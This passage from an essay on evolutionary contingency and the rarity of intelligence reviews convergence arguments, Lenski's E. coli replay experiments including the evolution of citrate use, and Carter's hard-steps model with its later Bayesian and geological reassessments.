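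Lineweaver also argued that if human beings are unique on Earth, they must be unique in the universe, because our closest relatives are here. This doesn't follow, because being closely related makes similarity more likely but isn't required for it. A dolphin is more closely related to a hippopotamus than to a shark, but it is shaped more like a shark.

### Cleverness without telescopes

Lineweaver's best argument is that a large brain doesn't necessarily lead to a radio telescope. Dolphins have had big brains for about 20 million years, and octopuses have evolved separately from us for 600 million, but neither has built one. Carl Sagan had suggested looking for "the functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature able to build and operate such a telescope. Lineweaver objected that we know of only one such species, which is a poor basis for claiming that evolution regularly produces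 them.

The obstacles are fairly easy to see in particular species. A dolphin has no hands and cannot light a fire under water. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so they cannot teach their young. Crows live longer and learn from one another, but a beak can do less than hands can. Chimpanzees have hands, long childhoods and local traditions of tool use, but those traditions have changed little over thousands of years.

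Human beings also have a culture that accumulates. One generation improves a tool, the next starts from the improved version, and eventually people own things that no individual could have invented. Other animals show at most traces of this. Neanderthals and other extinct humans had more of it, but they shared recent ancestors with us, so they hardly count as separate trials. So technological culture appeared once, whereas flexible problem-solving evolved repeatedly. Conway Morris's examples mostly support the recurrence of problem-solving, while Lineweaver's argument is mostly about technological culture.

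In a 1995 exchange with Carl Sagan, Ernst Mayr used a simple count to argue that advanced intelligence is improbable. Sagan wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that microbes, fungi and plants had never become smart, and that high intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 animal phyla, with the cephalopods as a doubtful second case. Sagan answered that microbes are our ancestors, so they did become smart. As Lineweaver points out, Mayr meant the microbes whose lineages split from ours, and bacteria have not become smart in the roughly 3 billion years since. Mayr's count shows that being smart is not better for most animals most of the time, since a brain uses a lot of energy and a clam can live without much of one.

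The success of only one phylum shows less about the planet as a whole. This calculation treats the 28 phyla as independent trials with equal chances, which favours Mayr's argument because sponges, for example, have no nerve cells to build on. If each phylum had a 5% chance of producing a technological species, about 76% of replays would contain at least one such species, and in nearly half of those replays only one phylum would succeed. If the chance per phylum were one in a billion, technology would almost never appear, but when it did, it would virtually always be confined to one phylum. We can only observe a history in which technology appeared, so the success of only one phylum favours a chance of one in a billion over 5% by only about two to one.

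## What experiments that rerun evolution show

Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale by starting the same population of bacteria many times and counting the failures as well as the successes. The Earth's history can't provide such a count, because nobody could have watched a history in which no observers appeared. Gould did not expect biologists to get this far. After proposing his replay in *Wonderful Life*, he wrote that "we can't possibly perform the experiment", which is still true for the planet as a whole. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) compared 51 laboratory studies of 17 species.

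Most of these studies used microbes, which reproduce so fast that researchers can follow thousands of generations. Many microbes also survive freezing, so researchers can thaw a sample from years ago and grow it beside its descendants.

### Three ways to rerun evolution

In the simplest design, researchers start several populations from the same ancestor, keep them in identical conditions and see whether they evolve alike. Any differences must come from random mutation and from luck in which mutations spread. This tests what Beatty called the unpredictability version of contingency. Of the 51 studies, 35 used this design.

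Another design comes closest to Gould's thought experiment. Researchers restart a population from frozen samples taken at different points in its history and count how often an outcome recurs. If it recurs only in replays that start after a certain date, something before that date must have made it more likely. This tests the causal-dependence version of Gould's argument, and the failures among the later replays show how much still depended on chance. Only five of the studies used this design.

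Researchers can also move populations with different histories into the same environment. If the populations become alike, their histories no longer matter, at least for the trait being studied. If they stay different, the outcome depended on where they started, so this design also tests causal dependence. Fourteen studies used it, some in combination with another design.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

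In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold and use up the glucose. That growth takes about 6.6 doublings, each of which is a generation, and the populations had passed 65,000 generations by 2018. That many human generations, at 25 years each, would take about 1.6 million years. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, so all new genetic variation in a population comes from its own mutations. Researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations.

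The twelve populations have changed in much the same direction. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011), a dissertation on the experiment, reports that all of them came to grow faster than their ancestor, with rapid gains at first and slower ones later. All evolved larger cells and lost the ability to use the sugar ribose. At least three genes had mutated in all twelve populations, although most genes had not mutated in any.

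The repetition is weaker at a finer scale. When the same gene mutated in several populations, the exact change in its DNA was almost always different. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Populations that grew about equally well on glucose could differ greatly on other sugars. After 2,000 generations, changes in growth on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much as changes in growth on glucose.

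Lenski deliberately kept the environment simple, and Blount points out that we should expect repetition when there is only one main niche. Even so, one population split into two types before generation 6,000, and they have coexisted ever since. One type grows faster on glucose, while the other survives better after the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on what leaks from dead cells of the first.

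### Separating selection, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues used these bacteria to measure how much of an outcome was due to selection, to chance and to history. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let these evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones had never adapted to maltose, and at first some grew on it much better than others.

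With three populations from each founder, the researchers could separate the three influences. Write the final value of a trait in the j-th population from founder i as

xᵢⱼ = m + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ

Here m is the average over all 36 populations. The term hᵢ is how much the populations from founder i, as a group, differ from that average, and cᵢⱼ is how much one population differs from the others with the same founder. The change in m during the experiment measures adaptation, the spread of the h values measures history, and the spread of the c values measures chance.

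Adaptation erased most of the initial differences in fitness, which in these experiments means the rate of growth in competition with another strain. History and chance had more influence on cell size, which mattered less to fitness. Selection therefore overrode history mainly for the trait it acted on most strongly.

Later experiments often but not always gave the same result, according to Blount and colleagues. Among 230 yeast strains bred from two very different parents, adaptation erased most of the effects of ancestry. But *E. coli* strains from different wild hosts adapted to the laboratory at different speeds. Convergence seemed less complete the longer populations had been apart and the more their earlier environments had differed.

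Two other studies got different results on whether an organism's starting point affects the traits it evolves. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that a virus's starting point affected its later mutations but not the resulting traits. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) found that both mutations and traits depended on the genes the bacteria started with.

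### Growth on citrate

The most famous result of Lenski's experiment came from citrate, which was never meant as food for the bacteria. The liquid they grow in contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. The microbiologist Bernard Davis added citrate to an earlier version of the recipe in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories kept it. *E. coli* cannot bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present, and microbiologists treat this as a defining feature of the species.

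In January 2003 Tim Cooper, a member of the laboratory, noticed that one of the twelve cultures was unusually cloudy. Contamination had explained every earlier case, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and tests showed that the *E. coli* were growing on citrate. The frozen sample already contained a few cells that could do this, so the accidental replay does not show that the ability evolved twice. The earliest citrate users that the researchers found were about 0.5% of the population in the sample from generation 31,500. None of the other eleven populations had any citrate users.

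Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in a 2008 paper. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time in any of the populations, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. An ordinary single mutation could not explain the delay, since each population had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every possible change to a single letter of its DNA to have occurred many times.

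If the mutation was simply rare, replays of evolution from the frozen samples should succeed equally often whatever the sample's date. If it depended on earlier mutations, replays from later samples should succeed more often. The researchers ran three sets of replays. In one, 72 populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the conditions of the original experiment. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where the main food was citrate, and waited 59 days in one case and 45 in the other.

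| Conditions | Replays | Produced citrate users | Earliest successful starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 72 | 4 | Generation 30,500 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | Generation 32,000 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | Generation 20,000 |

None of the 852 replays that began with cells from before generation 20,000 succeeded, compared with 17 of the 2,360 that began with later cells. In the largest of the three sets of replays, chance alone would produce a tilt this strong towards later cells about 8% of the time. For the three sets combined, the probability is less than one in 10,000.

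The size of the earlier mutations' effect is less certain. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain. If three were expected, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use was probably below 3 ÷ (8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Further tests of later cells gave a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, but based on only two successful cultures out of 280. The true increase could be much larger than twofold.

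Both versions of contingency that Beatty found in Gould's treatment of *Pikaia* apply here. The outcome depended on earlier events, and even with the necessary history in place, fewer than one replay in a hundred succeeded.

Blount later sequenced the genomes of 29 clones to find out what had changed. *E. coli* already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. An accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA placed a copy of *citT* beside a switch that works when oxygen is present. At first the cells could barely use citrate, but extra copies of the new arrangement made them much better at it.

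Later work also changed the explanation of why the earlier mutations mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to use citrate would have slightly benefited the original ancestor. But a cell that acquired it early would have had to compete with cells whose new mutations made them much better at using glucose. Those mutations spread, and the ability to use citrate became harmful in the cells that carried them. It became slightly useful again after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. By then, highly beneficial mutations had become rarer, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023), so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

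### How rare was it?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection*, challenged the idea that the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment was a rare event. They grew several strains under conditions that strongly favoured citrate use. Citrate users appeared in as few as 12 generations, and their growth improved within 100. The researchers concluded that the long delay in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions.

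Blount and colleagues replied that obtaining the new mutants had required prolonged, intense and focused selection. In Lenski's experiment, a cell that gained a little from citrate still had to compete for glucose every day and had only a 1% chance of getting into the next flask. The 2016 experiment removed most of that competition, so the two results are compatible. Ashley Taylor, who reported on the dispute for The Scientist, called it "more about semantics than science" (Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*).

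The objection still matters for estimates of probability, because it shows that the same innovation, in the same species, can be rare in one environment and evolve quickly in another. A single probability for evolving citrate use means little unless we specify the bacteria's environment. The same must be true of intelligence, and we know much less about which environments favour it.

The starting strain matters too. Lenski used a strain called B, while much of the 2016 work used K-12. The CitT protein expels another molecule, such as succinate, each time it lets citrate in, and the cell needs a second protein, DctA, to bring that molecule back and get the full benefit. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) explains that K-12 switches on DctA when succinate is present, but B needs a mutation to do so. B therefore faced an extra obstacle because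 of a difference between the strains that had nothing to do with citrate in a flask.

### Alternative histories of a protein

Researchers can use frozen bacteria to rerun only the last few decades of evolution. To study earlier evolution, Joseph Thornton's group at the University of Chicago reconstructs ancient proteins. The group compares the sequences of related proteins in living species, infers the sequence of their common ancestor, and makes that protein in the laboratory.

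One of these ancestors belonged to the family of steroid receptors, proteins that attach to particular DNA sequences and control nearby genes in response to hormones. It attached to the same sequence as today's oestrogen receptors. After its gene duplicated, one copy evolved to attach mainly to a different sequence, the one that testosterone and cortisol receptors attach to today. Three changes in the part of the protein that touches the DNA caused this switch. But with those changes alone, the protein held the DNA too weakly to work. Eleven other changes elsewhere in the protein had strengthened its hold on both sequences, so it still worked after the switch.

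Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017), in *Alternate evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, looked for other ways the switch could have happened. They took the ancestor with the eleven strengthening changes and varied four positions, the three that had changed historically and one beside them. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there were 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations. They put them all into yeast cells that glowed when the protein attached to the right DNA, and sorted the cells by brightness.

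They found 828 new combinations that recognised the new sequence at least as well as the historical one did and did not recognise the old sequence. That is only about one combination in 200, but 64 of the 828 could be reached from the ancestor in three or fewer mutations, with the protein still working at every step. The historical result was also three mutations away.

The researchers then tested whether the starting point mattered. Of the variants that recognised the old sequence, more than 90% could reach the new function in three steps or fewer, but most pairs of starting points led to completely different sets of solutions. Gould's distinction between the general and specific claims fits this protein well, because the function was likely to evolve from almost any nearby starting point, while its exact molecular form depended on history.

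Even the function became harder to reach without the eleven earlier changes. The number of combinations that recognised only the new sequence fell by a factor of about 20. More than a quarter of the possible starting points had no working path to the new function, and the shortest path from the actual ancestor took five steps. Natural selection for the new function could not have produced the eleven changes, because they did not provide that function.

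Living descendants have kept the historical version, so it may have had some advantage that the yeast test could not detect. Starr and colleagues suggest that later mutations may instead have made it hard to lose, and that the protein may have turned out as it did "for no good reason at all".

Biologists call this dependence of one mutation's effect on other mutations epistasis. Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Thornton (2022) measured how quickly epistasis makes evolution unpredictable by testing every possible single amino-acid change in a series of ancient and living steroid receptors that span 700 million years. The effects of most changes drifted gradually until they bore little relation to the original effects, so a mutation that would have been harmless in an early receptor might be very harmful in a later one.

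Victoria Xie, Bryan Dickinson and colleagues, including Thornton, had found something similar in 2021 by evolving a different family of proteins in the laboratory. They repeatedly selected reconstructed ancestral proteins for the same new binding preference. Runs that started from the same ancestor shared some mutations, but runs that started from distantly related proteins shared almost none, even though selection was strong and identical.

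An evolutionary outcome can depend on earlier mutations and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that the same mutations occurred in many populations, and that many of them were useful only after others had occurred. If nearly every population acquires the first mutation, the second can be common even though it is contingent on the first.

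Another replay from Lenski's experiment shows that an outcome may also look like luck when it is not. In one of the twelve populations, an early lineage with lower fitness eventually drove a fitter one extinct. Fitness measurements at the time would have predicted the wrong winner. When Robert Woods and colleagues restarted the competition from frozen cells, they found that the eventual winners were more likely to acquire highly beneficial mutations. Gould suspected that survival in the Burgess Shale was a lottery partly because nobody could have picked the survivors in advance, but those survivors may also have had advantages that were hard to see at the time.

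### Computer programs, clusters of cells and animals in the wild

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Researchers can keep a perfect record of their history. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave such programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. The most complex operation, comparing two numbers digit by digit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations, by a different route each time. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which the researchers did not reward the simpler operations.

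That experiment partly supports both sides of the argument. A complex ability can evolve by many routes, as Gould's critics suppose, but those routes may exist only if the intermediate stages are useful for something. A year earlier, Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell had found that digital organisms without a history reached many different end states, even in a very simple environment. According to Blount, the organisms became more restricted to particular end states as they accumulated history. That fits Powell's argument that some repetition in nature results from shared history.

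The evolution of bodies with many cells is more relevant to the question of intelligence, and some versions of it repeat easily. William Ratcliff's group works with "snowflake" yeast, in which new cells stay attached to their parents and form clusters. In 2023 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that after 600 days of selection for larger clusters, all five populations that grew without using oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. In 2025 Kai Tong, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that yeast in ten populations had doubled their whole set of chromosomes within the first 50 days and stayed that way for another 950. The doubling produced larger cells, and so larger clusters.

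The results were less uniform when selection came from a predator. Matthew Herron and colleagues (2019) exposed five populations of a single-celled green alga to a microscopic animal that eats single cells. Two of the populations evolved many-celled forms within a year. Clusters like these are far simpler than an animal. The yeast also had an advantage because the researchers began with cells that already stuck together.

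Sinéad Collins and Graham Bell found two starkly different responses among just five populations of algae that evolved with extra carbon dioxide. But a population's past can also reduce the variety of results, even when its surroundings differ from place to place, which might be expected to increase it. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report this for *E. coli* in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*.

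Fewer experiments have been done outdoors, and most have lasted only years or decades. Blount and colleagues review some in which guppies freed from predators evolved slower life cycles and lizards restricted to narrow perches evolved shorter legs. The results so far are highly repeatable. But wild populations start with a lot of genetic variation, so they can evolve in the same way by using the same existing genes, even if the same new mutations don't occur.

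In 1992 researchers moved marine snails from a Swedish shore with many crabs to a small, wave-beaten rock that had lost its own snails. Over the next 30 years the population came to resemble snails from other wave-beaten rocks, in both shells and genes, much as the researchers had predicted (Garcia Castillo et al., 2024). The prediction was unusually easy because the same adaptation had already happened nearby in the same species.

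Sticklebacks in the lakes of western Canada show how history can matter even when adaptation repeats. Over the past 12,000 years, sticklebacks from the sea colonised many new lakes and repeatedly lost much of their bony armour, often through the same gene. In a few lakes they also formed two types, one living near the bottom and the other in open water. The biologist J. D. McPhail found that the sea had flooded those lakes a second time, some 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first, and had probably brought in a second wave of fish. The lakes with only one type seemed to have much the same environment but had not been flooded a second time.

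### From flasks to nervous systems

Gains in fitness are the most repeatable result in these experiments, and the same genes often change when populations start from the same ancestor. Exact mutations seldom recur, and a rare innovation, such as citrate use, may appear in one population and never in the others. Intelligence seems more like citrate use than faster growth, because it needs parts that already exist and is useful only in some circumstances.

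Even if that comparison is right, it does not make intelligence as improbable as Gould thought. One success in twelve populations is statistically compatible with any chance from about 0.2% to 38% per population, and even the lower end is far above Ayala's estimate for intelligence. The experiment is also a fairer sample than the history of the Earth, because Lenski could have recorded no successes in twelve, whereas nobody would have been here to record that intelligence had failed to evolve.

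Differences in population size make it harder to compare these experiments with nature. Each flask holds about 500 million cells at its fullest. At the mutation rate Blount estimated for the later cells, one flask would produce a citrate user about once every eight years. The oceans contain something like 10²⁹ microbes, so a mutation this rare would happen there constantly. Laboratory replays may therefore greatly understate how easily microbes evolve new abilities in nature. They are a worse guide to the evolution of large animals, whose populations are often smaller than the number of bacteria in a drop of Lenski's cultures.

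The experiments also start with organisms that already work well. No bacterium, digital organism or cluster of yeast in these studies has evolved anything like a nerve cell, and nobody has rerun the origin of the complex cells that make up animals. The experiments therefore don't reduce the uncertainty that convergence left about how difficult those steps are.

Convergence weakens as lineages become more distantly related, which is a further problem for claims about other planets. Even two strains of *E. coli*, which share nearly all their biochemistry, needed different mutations to make full use of citrate. Aliens would share no ancestry with us, so Lineweaver's doubts about them apply to these experiments too.

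## What the timing of life's history shows

Rocks record roughly when complex cells appeared, though nobody has rerun their origin in a laboratory. Dates like this tell us something about how hard a transition was, but we have to interpret them carefully because we could only have existed on a planet where every necessary transition happened in time.

### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter used these dates in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), published the same year as Gould's "Mind and Supermind". He compared the roughly 4 billion years that evolution on Earth had taken to produce a scientific civilisation with the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun would burn hydrogen steadily. Carter saw no reason for the two numbers to be so close, because the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, while the Sun's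 lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity.

Carter then considered how long evolution would take on average to produce a civilisation on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when the Sun was young, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. If the average were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated processes would have to take about the same time, which he thought unlikely. That left an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Nearly every planet would then lose its star before a civilisation arose. Nothing would make the few exceptions arise very early, so they would usually appear well into their star's life, as we did.

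Carter preferred this last possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare, even if planets like ours are common. The argument relies on an observation selection effect, because observers exist only on planets where evolution was fast enough to produce them.

When Carter presented the paper, the astronomer William McCrea remarked that it seemed almost as though evolution had to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future end of the Sun had not affected our past development. A star's end doesn't speed up evolution on any planet, but it excludes planets where intelligent life evolves too slowly from the sample of planets with observers.

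### The arithmetic of hard steps

Carter then asked how many improbable transitions there had been. He supposed that the path to civilisation included n hard steps, meaning transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. He ignored the easier steps, since they would almost certainly happen in time.

Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. Its chance of happening within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than t. If n such steps must happen in a fixed order, then

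P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that complete all the steps before their habitable time T runs out. Dividing the formula by its value at T gives the chance that such a planet had already finished by time t:

P(finished by t, given success by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The rates cancel out of this expression. Its derivative, ntⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ, is the probability density of the finishing time, so later finishes become more likely as n grows. The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) of habitable time. The steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T, which on average divide it into n + 1 equal parts.

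On Carter's figures, humans arrived after 40% of the available time. The chance of arriving that early is 40% with one hard step, 16% with two and 6% with three. Carter therefore settled on one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates.

Because the rates cancel, n gives the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was. Suppose there are two hard steps. If each has an expected wait of ten times the habitable period, about one planet in 200 completes both. If each has an expected wait of a million times that period, about one in 2 trillion does. In both cases, the successful planets complete the second step, on average, two-thirds of the way through the habitable period. Carter noted that a single step could make our civilisation the only one in the galaxy if its expected wait were long enough.

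### Counting the steps again

Carter recognised that the Earth might become uninhabitable well before the Sun burned out, which would allow for more hard steps, but he considered this assumption ad hoc. Climate models later supported it. As the Sun brightens, rocks should weather faster and remove carbon dioxide from the air, leaving too little for plants to survive in about a billion years.

Dividing the elapsed time by the remaining time gives an estimate of the number of hard steps, n, because the two average nT/(n + 1) and T/(n + 1), where T is the total habitable time. The Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago, so with 1 billion years left, the estimate is about 4.4 hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2008 Andrew Watson found that four steps fitted best and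 Carter revised his number to five or six. David Waltham later found that models with as many as twelve were statistically acceptable.

The range is wide because our arrival gives us only one finishing time to work from. We arrived 4.4 billion years into a 5.4-billion-year window, and the probability density for finishing at that point is only about 2.2 times as high with five hard steps as with one.

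The spacing of the steps might provide more evidence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compared eight published lists of candidate steps. The five most common were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The earliest firm evidence for each step dates from an average of 0.84 billion years after the earliest firm evidence for the previous one. Under the model, five hard steps in 5.4 billion years should be about 0.9 billion years apart, so the observed spacing seems to fit well.

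The match is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers knew the dates when they chose the candidate steps. The steps are also, if anything, too evenly spaced. Random points are evenly spaced only on average, and the longest gap in a single history will usually be many times the shortest. Here the longest is only two or three times the shortest, and four random gaps would be that similar at most about one time in ten.

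### From the number of steps to their difficulty

Later researchers used Bayes' theorem to estimate the rates. They had to start with a prior, the probability they gave to each possible rate before looking at the dates. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that life's early start is some evidence that life begins easily, but that their answer depended mainly on the prior. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, it can appear only on planets where life started early, so observers would see an early start even if life rarely begins.

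In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) jointly estimated the rates at which life and intelligence emerge, using the dates when each appeared on Earth. The dates favoured a rapid origin of life over a slow one by about 3 to 1, or 9 to 1 if disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago come from living things. The evidence about intelligence was much weaker. The hypothesis that intelligence usually takes far longer than it did on Earth fit the dates only about 1.5 times as well as the average across all possible rates. Kipping described this as 3:2 betting odds that intelligence would rarely emerge again.

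Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, repeated the calculation for life after a genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. If life and intelligence were both hard steps, life should on average have begun a third of the way through the habitable period, or about 1.8 billion years in. It seems to have taken 0.2 billion years at most. For a start this early, the minimum odds in favour of rapid life are

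T / (2 × time to first evidence of life) = 5.3 / (2 × 0.2) ≈ 13 to 1

This supports Gould's suspicion that the origin of life was nearly inevitable, at least on a planet like the early Earth. Kipping cautions that the new date may prove wrong and that such planets may be rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were far more pessimistic about intelligence. They assumed that the expected wait for each transition could be anything from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁹ years, with every tenfold range equally likely. In one version, the transitions were life, complex cells and intelligence. Before taking account of when these appeared on Earth, they put a 27% probability on rates that would give the Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Afterwards, that probability fell to 0.2%, and they put about a 70% probability on rates that gave the Earth less than one chance in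 10²⁴, so low that we should probably be alone in the observable universe.

The dates ruled out short waits, but they could not distinguish long waits from enormously long ones, since both lead to the same dates on planets where intelligent life evolves. The 70% therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had capped the expected wait at about 40 billion years, they would have found a 10% probability that the Earth had better than a 10% chance of producing intelligent life. They considered such a limit unrealistic, since a transition might need a rare combination of many separate changes. That is possible, but the fossil record gives no reason to choose 10¹⁹ years over 10¹² years as the limit.

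Their model makes a prediction astronomers can check. The chance of success is proportional to Tⁿ, and small red dwarf stars last for about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable period. With only two hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable that long would be 40,000 times as likely as ours to produce intelligence. If we are typical observers, it is odd that we orbit a star like the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red dwarf planets much less suitable for complex life. Finding that these planets are as suitable as the Earth would cast doubt on either the hard-steps model or the assumption that we are typical.

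### A longer future for the Earth

The estimated number of hard steps also depends on a forecast of the Earth's climate, which has changed. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In their model, the roots of struggling plants release less carbon dioxide into the soil, so rocks weather more slowly. Atmospheric carbon dioxide then falls more slowly and, for a time, rises, so plants eventually die from heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide.

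This could give land plants up to 1.86 billion years, which makes the estimate of n 4.4 ÷ 1.86, or about 2.4, so Carter's original estimate of one or two no longer looks far off. However, the climate model is simple, and under less favourable assumptions about weathering, plants last only about half a billion years, which would raise the estimate to nearly nine. The 1.86-billion-year figure also depends on plants surviving at 65°C, which one grass can do with help from a virus-carrying fungus. Graham and colleagues suggest that fewer hard steps may mean intelligence is less rare, but point out that even one step can be improbable enough to make it extremely rare.

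### A planet that had to change first

In a 2024 reassessment, Mills and colleagues challenge a more basic part of Carter's argument. Carter could think of no reason for intelligence to have been delayed on Earth, so he rejected the idea that it evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists know of several possible reasons. Earth could not have supported human beings for most of its history, and for about half of that history the air contained almost no oxygen.

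Oxygen first became a lasting part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. It did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need a little more than half of today's oxygen. Fire needs nearly 90% of today's level, so an industrial civilisation based on burning fuel was also impossible until oxygen rose high enough.

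Mills and colleagues suggest that each of the five popular candidates may have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They also suggest why a transition that was not improbable might still appear only once. Evidence of other origins may have disappeared, or the first success may have prevented later ones, as Vermeij had argued. A successful group can also destroy the conditions in which it arose, and they call this "pulling up the ladder".

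| Candidate | What it may have waited for | Why it may look unique |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | Existing life outcompeted newcomers, or oxygen ruined the chemistry |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | Cooler seas, or more land and fresh water | The first group outcompeted slower starters |
| Complex cells | A trace of oxygen | Similar lineages died out |
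| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% of today's oxygen | Early animals filled the available niches |
| *Homo sapiens* | More than half of today's oxygen | Our species may have displaced its rivals |

If the wait for an intelligent animal began only 400 million years ago, Carter's coincidence largely disappears. With a billion years left, the elapsed time is 0.4 times the remaining time, so our arrival no longer suggests even one hard step since then. It doesn't rule one out either, because a single hard step would finish this early about 29% of the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar assumption, that the final two transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen. Short waits became more probable, but more than 60% of the probability was still on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. This result also depends on the upper limit on the waits.

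The delay still needs an explanation. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen was probably bound to accumulate once photosynthesis released it, whether this took 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. The later rise may also have followed from the way the Earth recycles its chemicals. If they are wrong, and a planet like ours usually takes 50 billion years to build up enough oxygen, intelligence would be about as rare as Carter thought, but because of geology rather than biology. Mills and colleagues accept that such hard steps are possible. They say their alternative to Carter's model can be tested, but that they have not refuted his.

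Telescope observations may help decide between the two. Oxygen-rich air should be rare on Earthlike planets if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step, but common on the older ones if Mills and colleagues are right.

Researchers still use the idea of hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) acknowledges the reassessment as an alternative with no hard steps, but focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two steps Carter first proposed.

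### Complex cells

The strongest case for a hard step is probably the origin of complex, or eukaryotic, cells. Animals, plants and fungi all consist of these cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and usually get energy from mitochondria. The first eukaryotic cell probably formed when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, another kind of simple cell. All known eukaryotic cells descend from one common ancestor.

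Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two obstacles. Cells use elaborate machinery to take in other cells, and only complex cells are known to have it, so it is unclear how the bacterium got inside. Once inside, it would have leaked DNA that interrupted the host's genes, and the host would have had to evolve defences before the damage wiped out its small population.

Mills and colleagues reply that similar mergers may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. Some puzzling fossils from the long period before animals evolved may belong to the lineages that died out. Their best evidence that such events can go unnoticed is *Paulinella*, a photosynthetic amoeba. Its ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, a different one from the bacterium that the ancestors of algae and land plants took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists had generally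 believed that complex cells acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only that first time. Only three such species of amoeba are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis this way twice.

*Paulinella* shows that a single surviving origin can mislead us, but its ancestors were already complex cells that could swallow other cells, so it is weak evidence about how easily two simple cells could merge. Oxygen does not fully explain when complex cells appeared. There was probably enough for them by 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest known fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. Earlier complex cells may have existed without leaving a trace. If they did not exist, complex cells took more than half a billion years to appear after there was enough oxygen.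 Their origin being a hard step could explain that delay, but so could a shortage of nutrients or some other condition.

### A few bottlenecks or countless accidents

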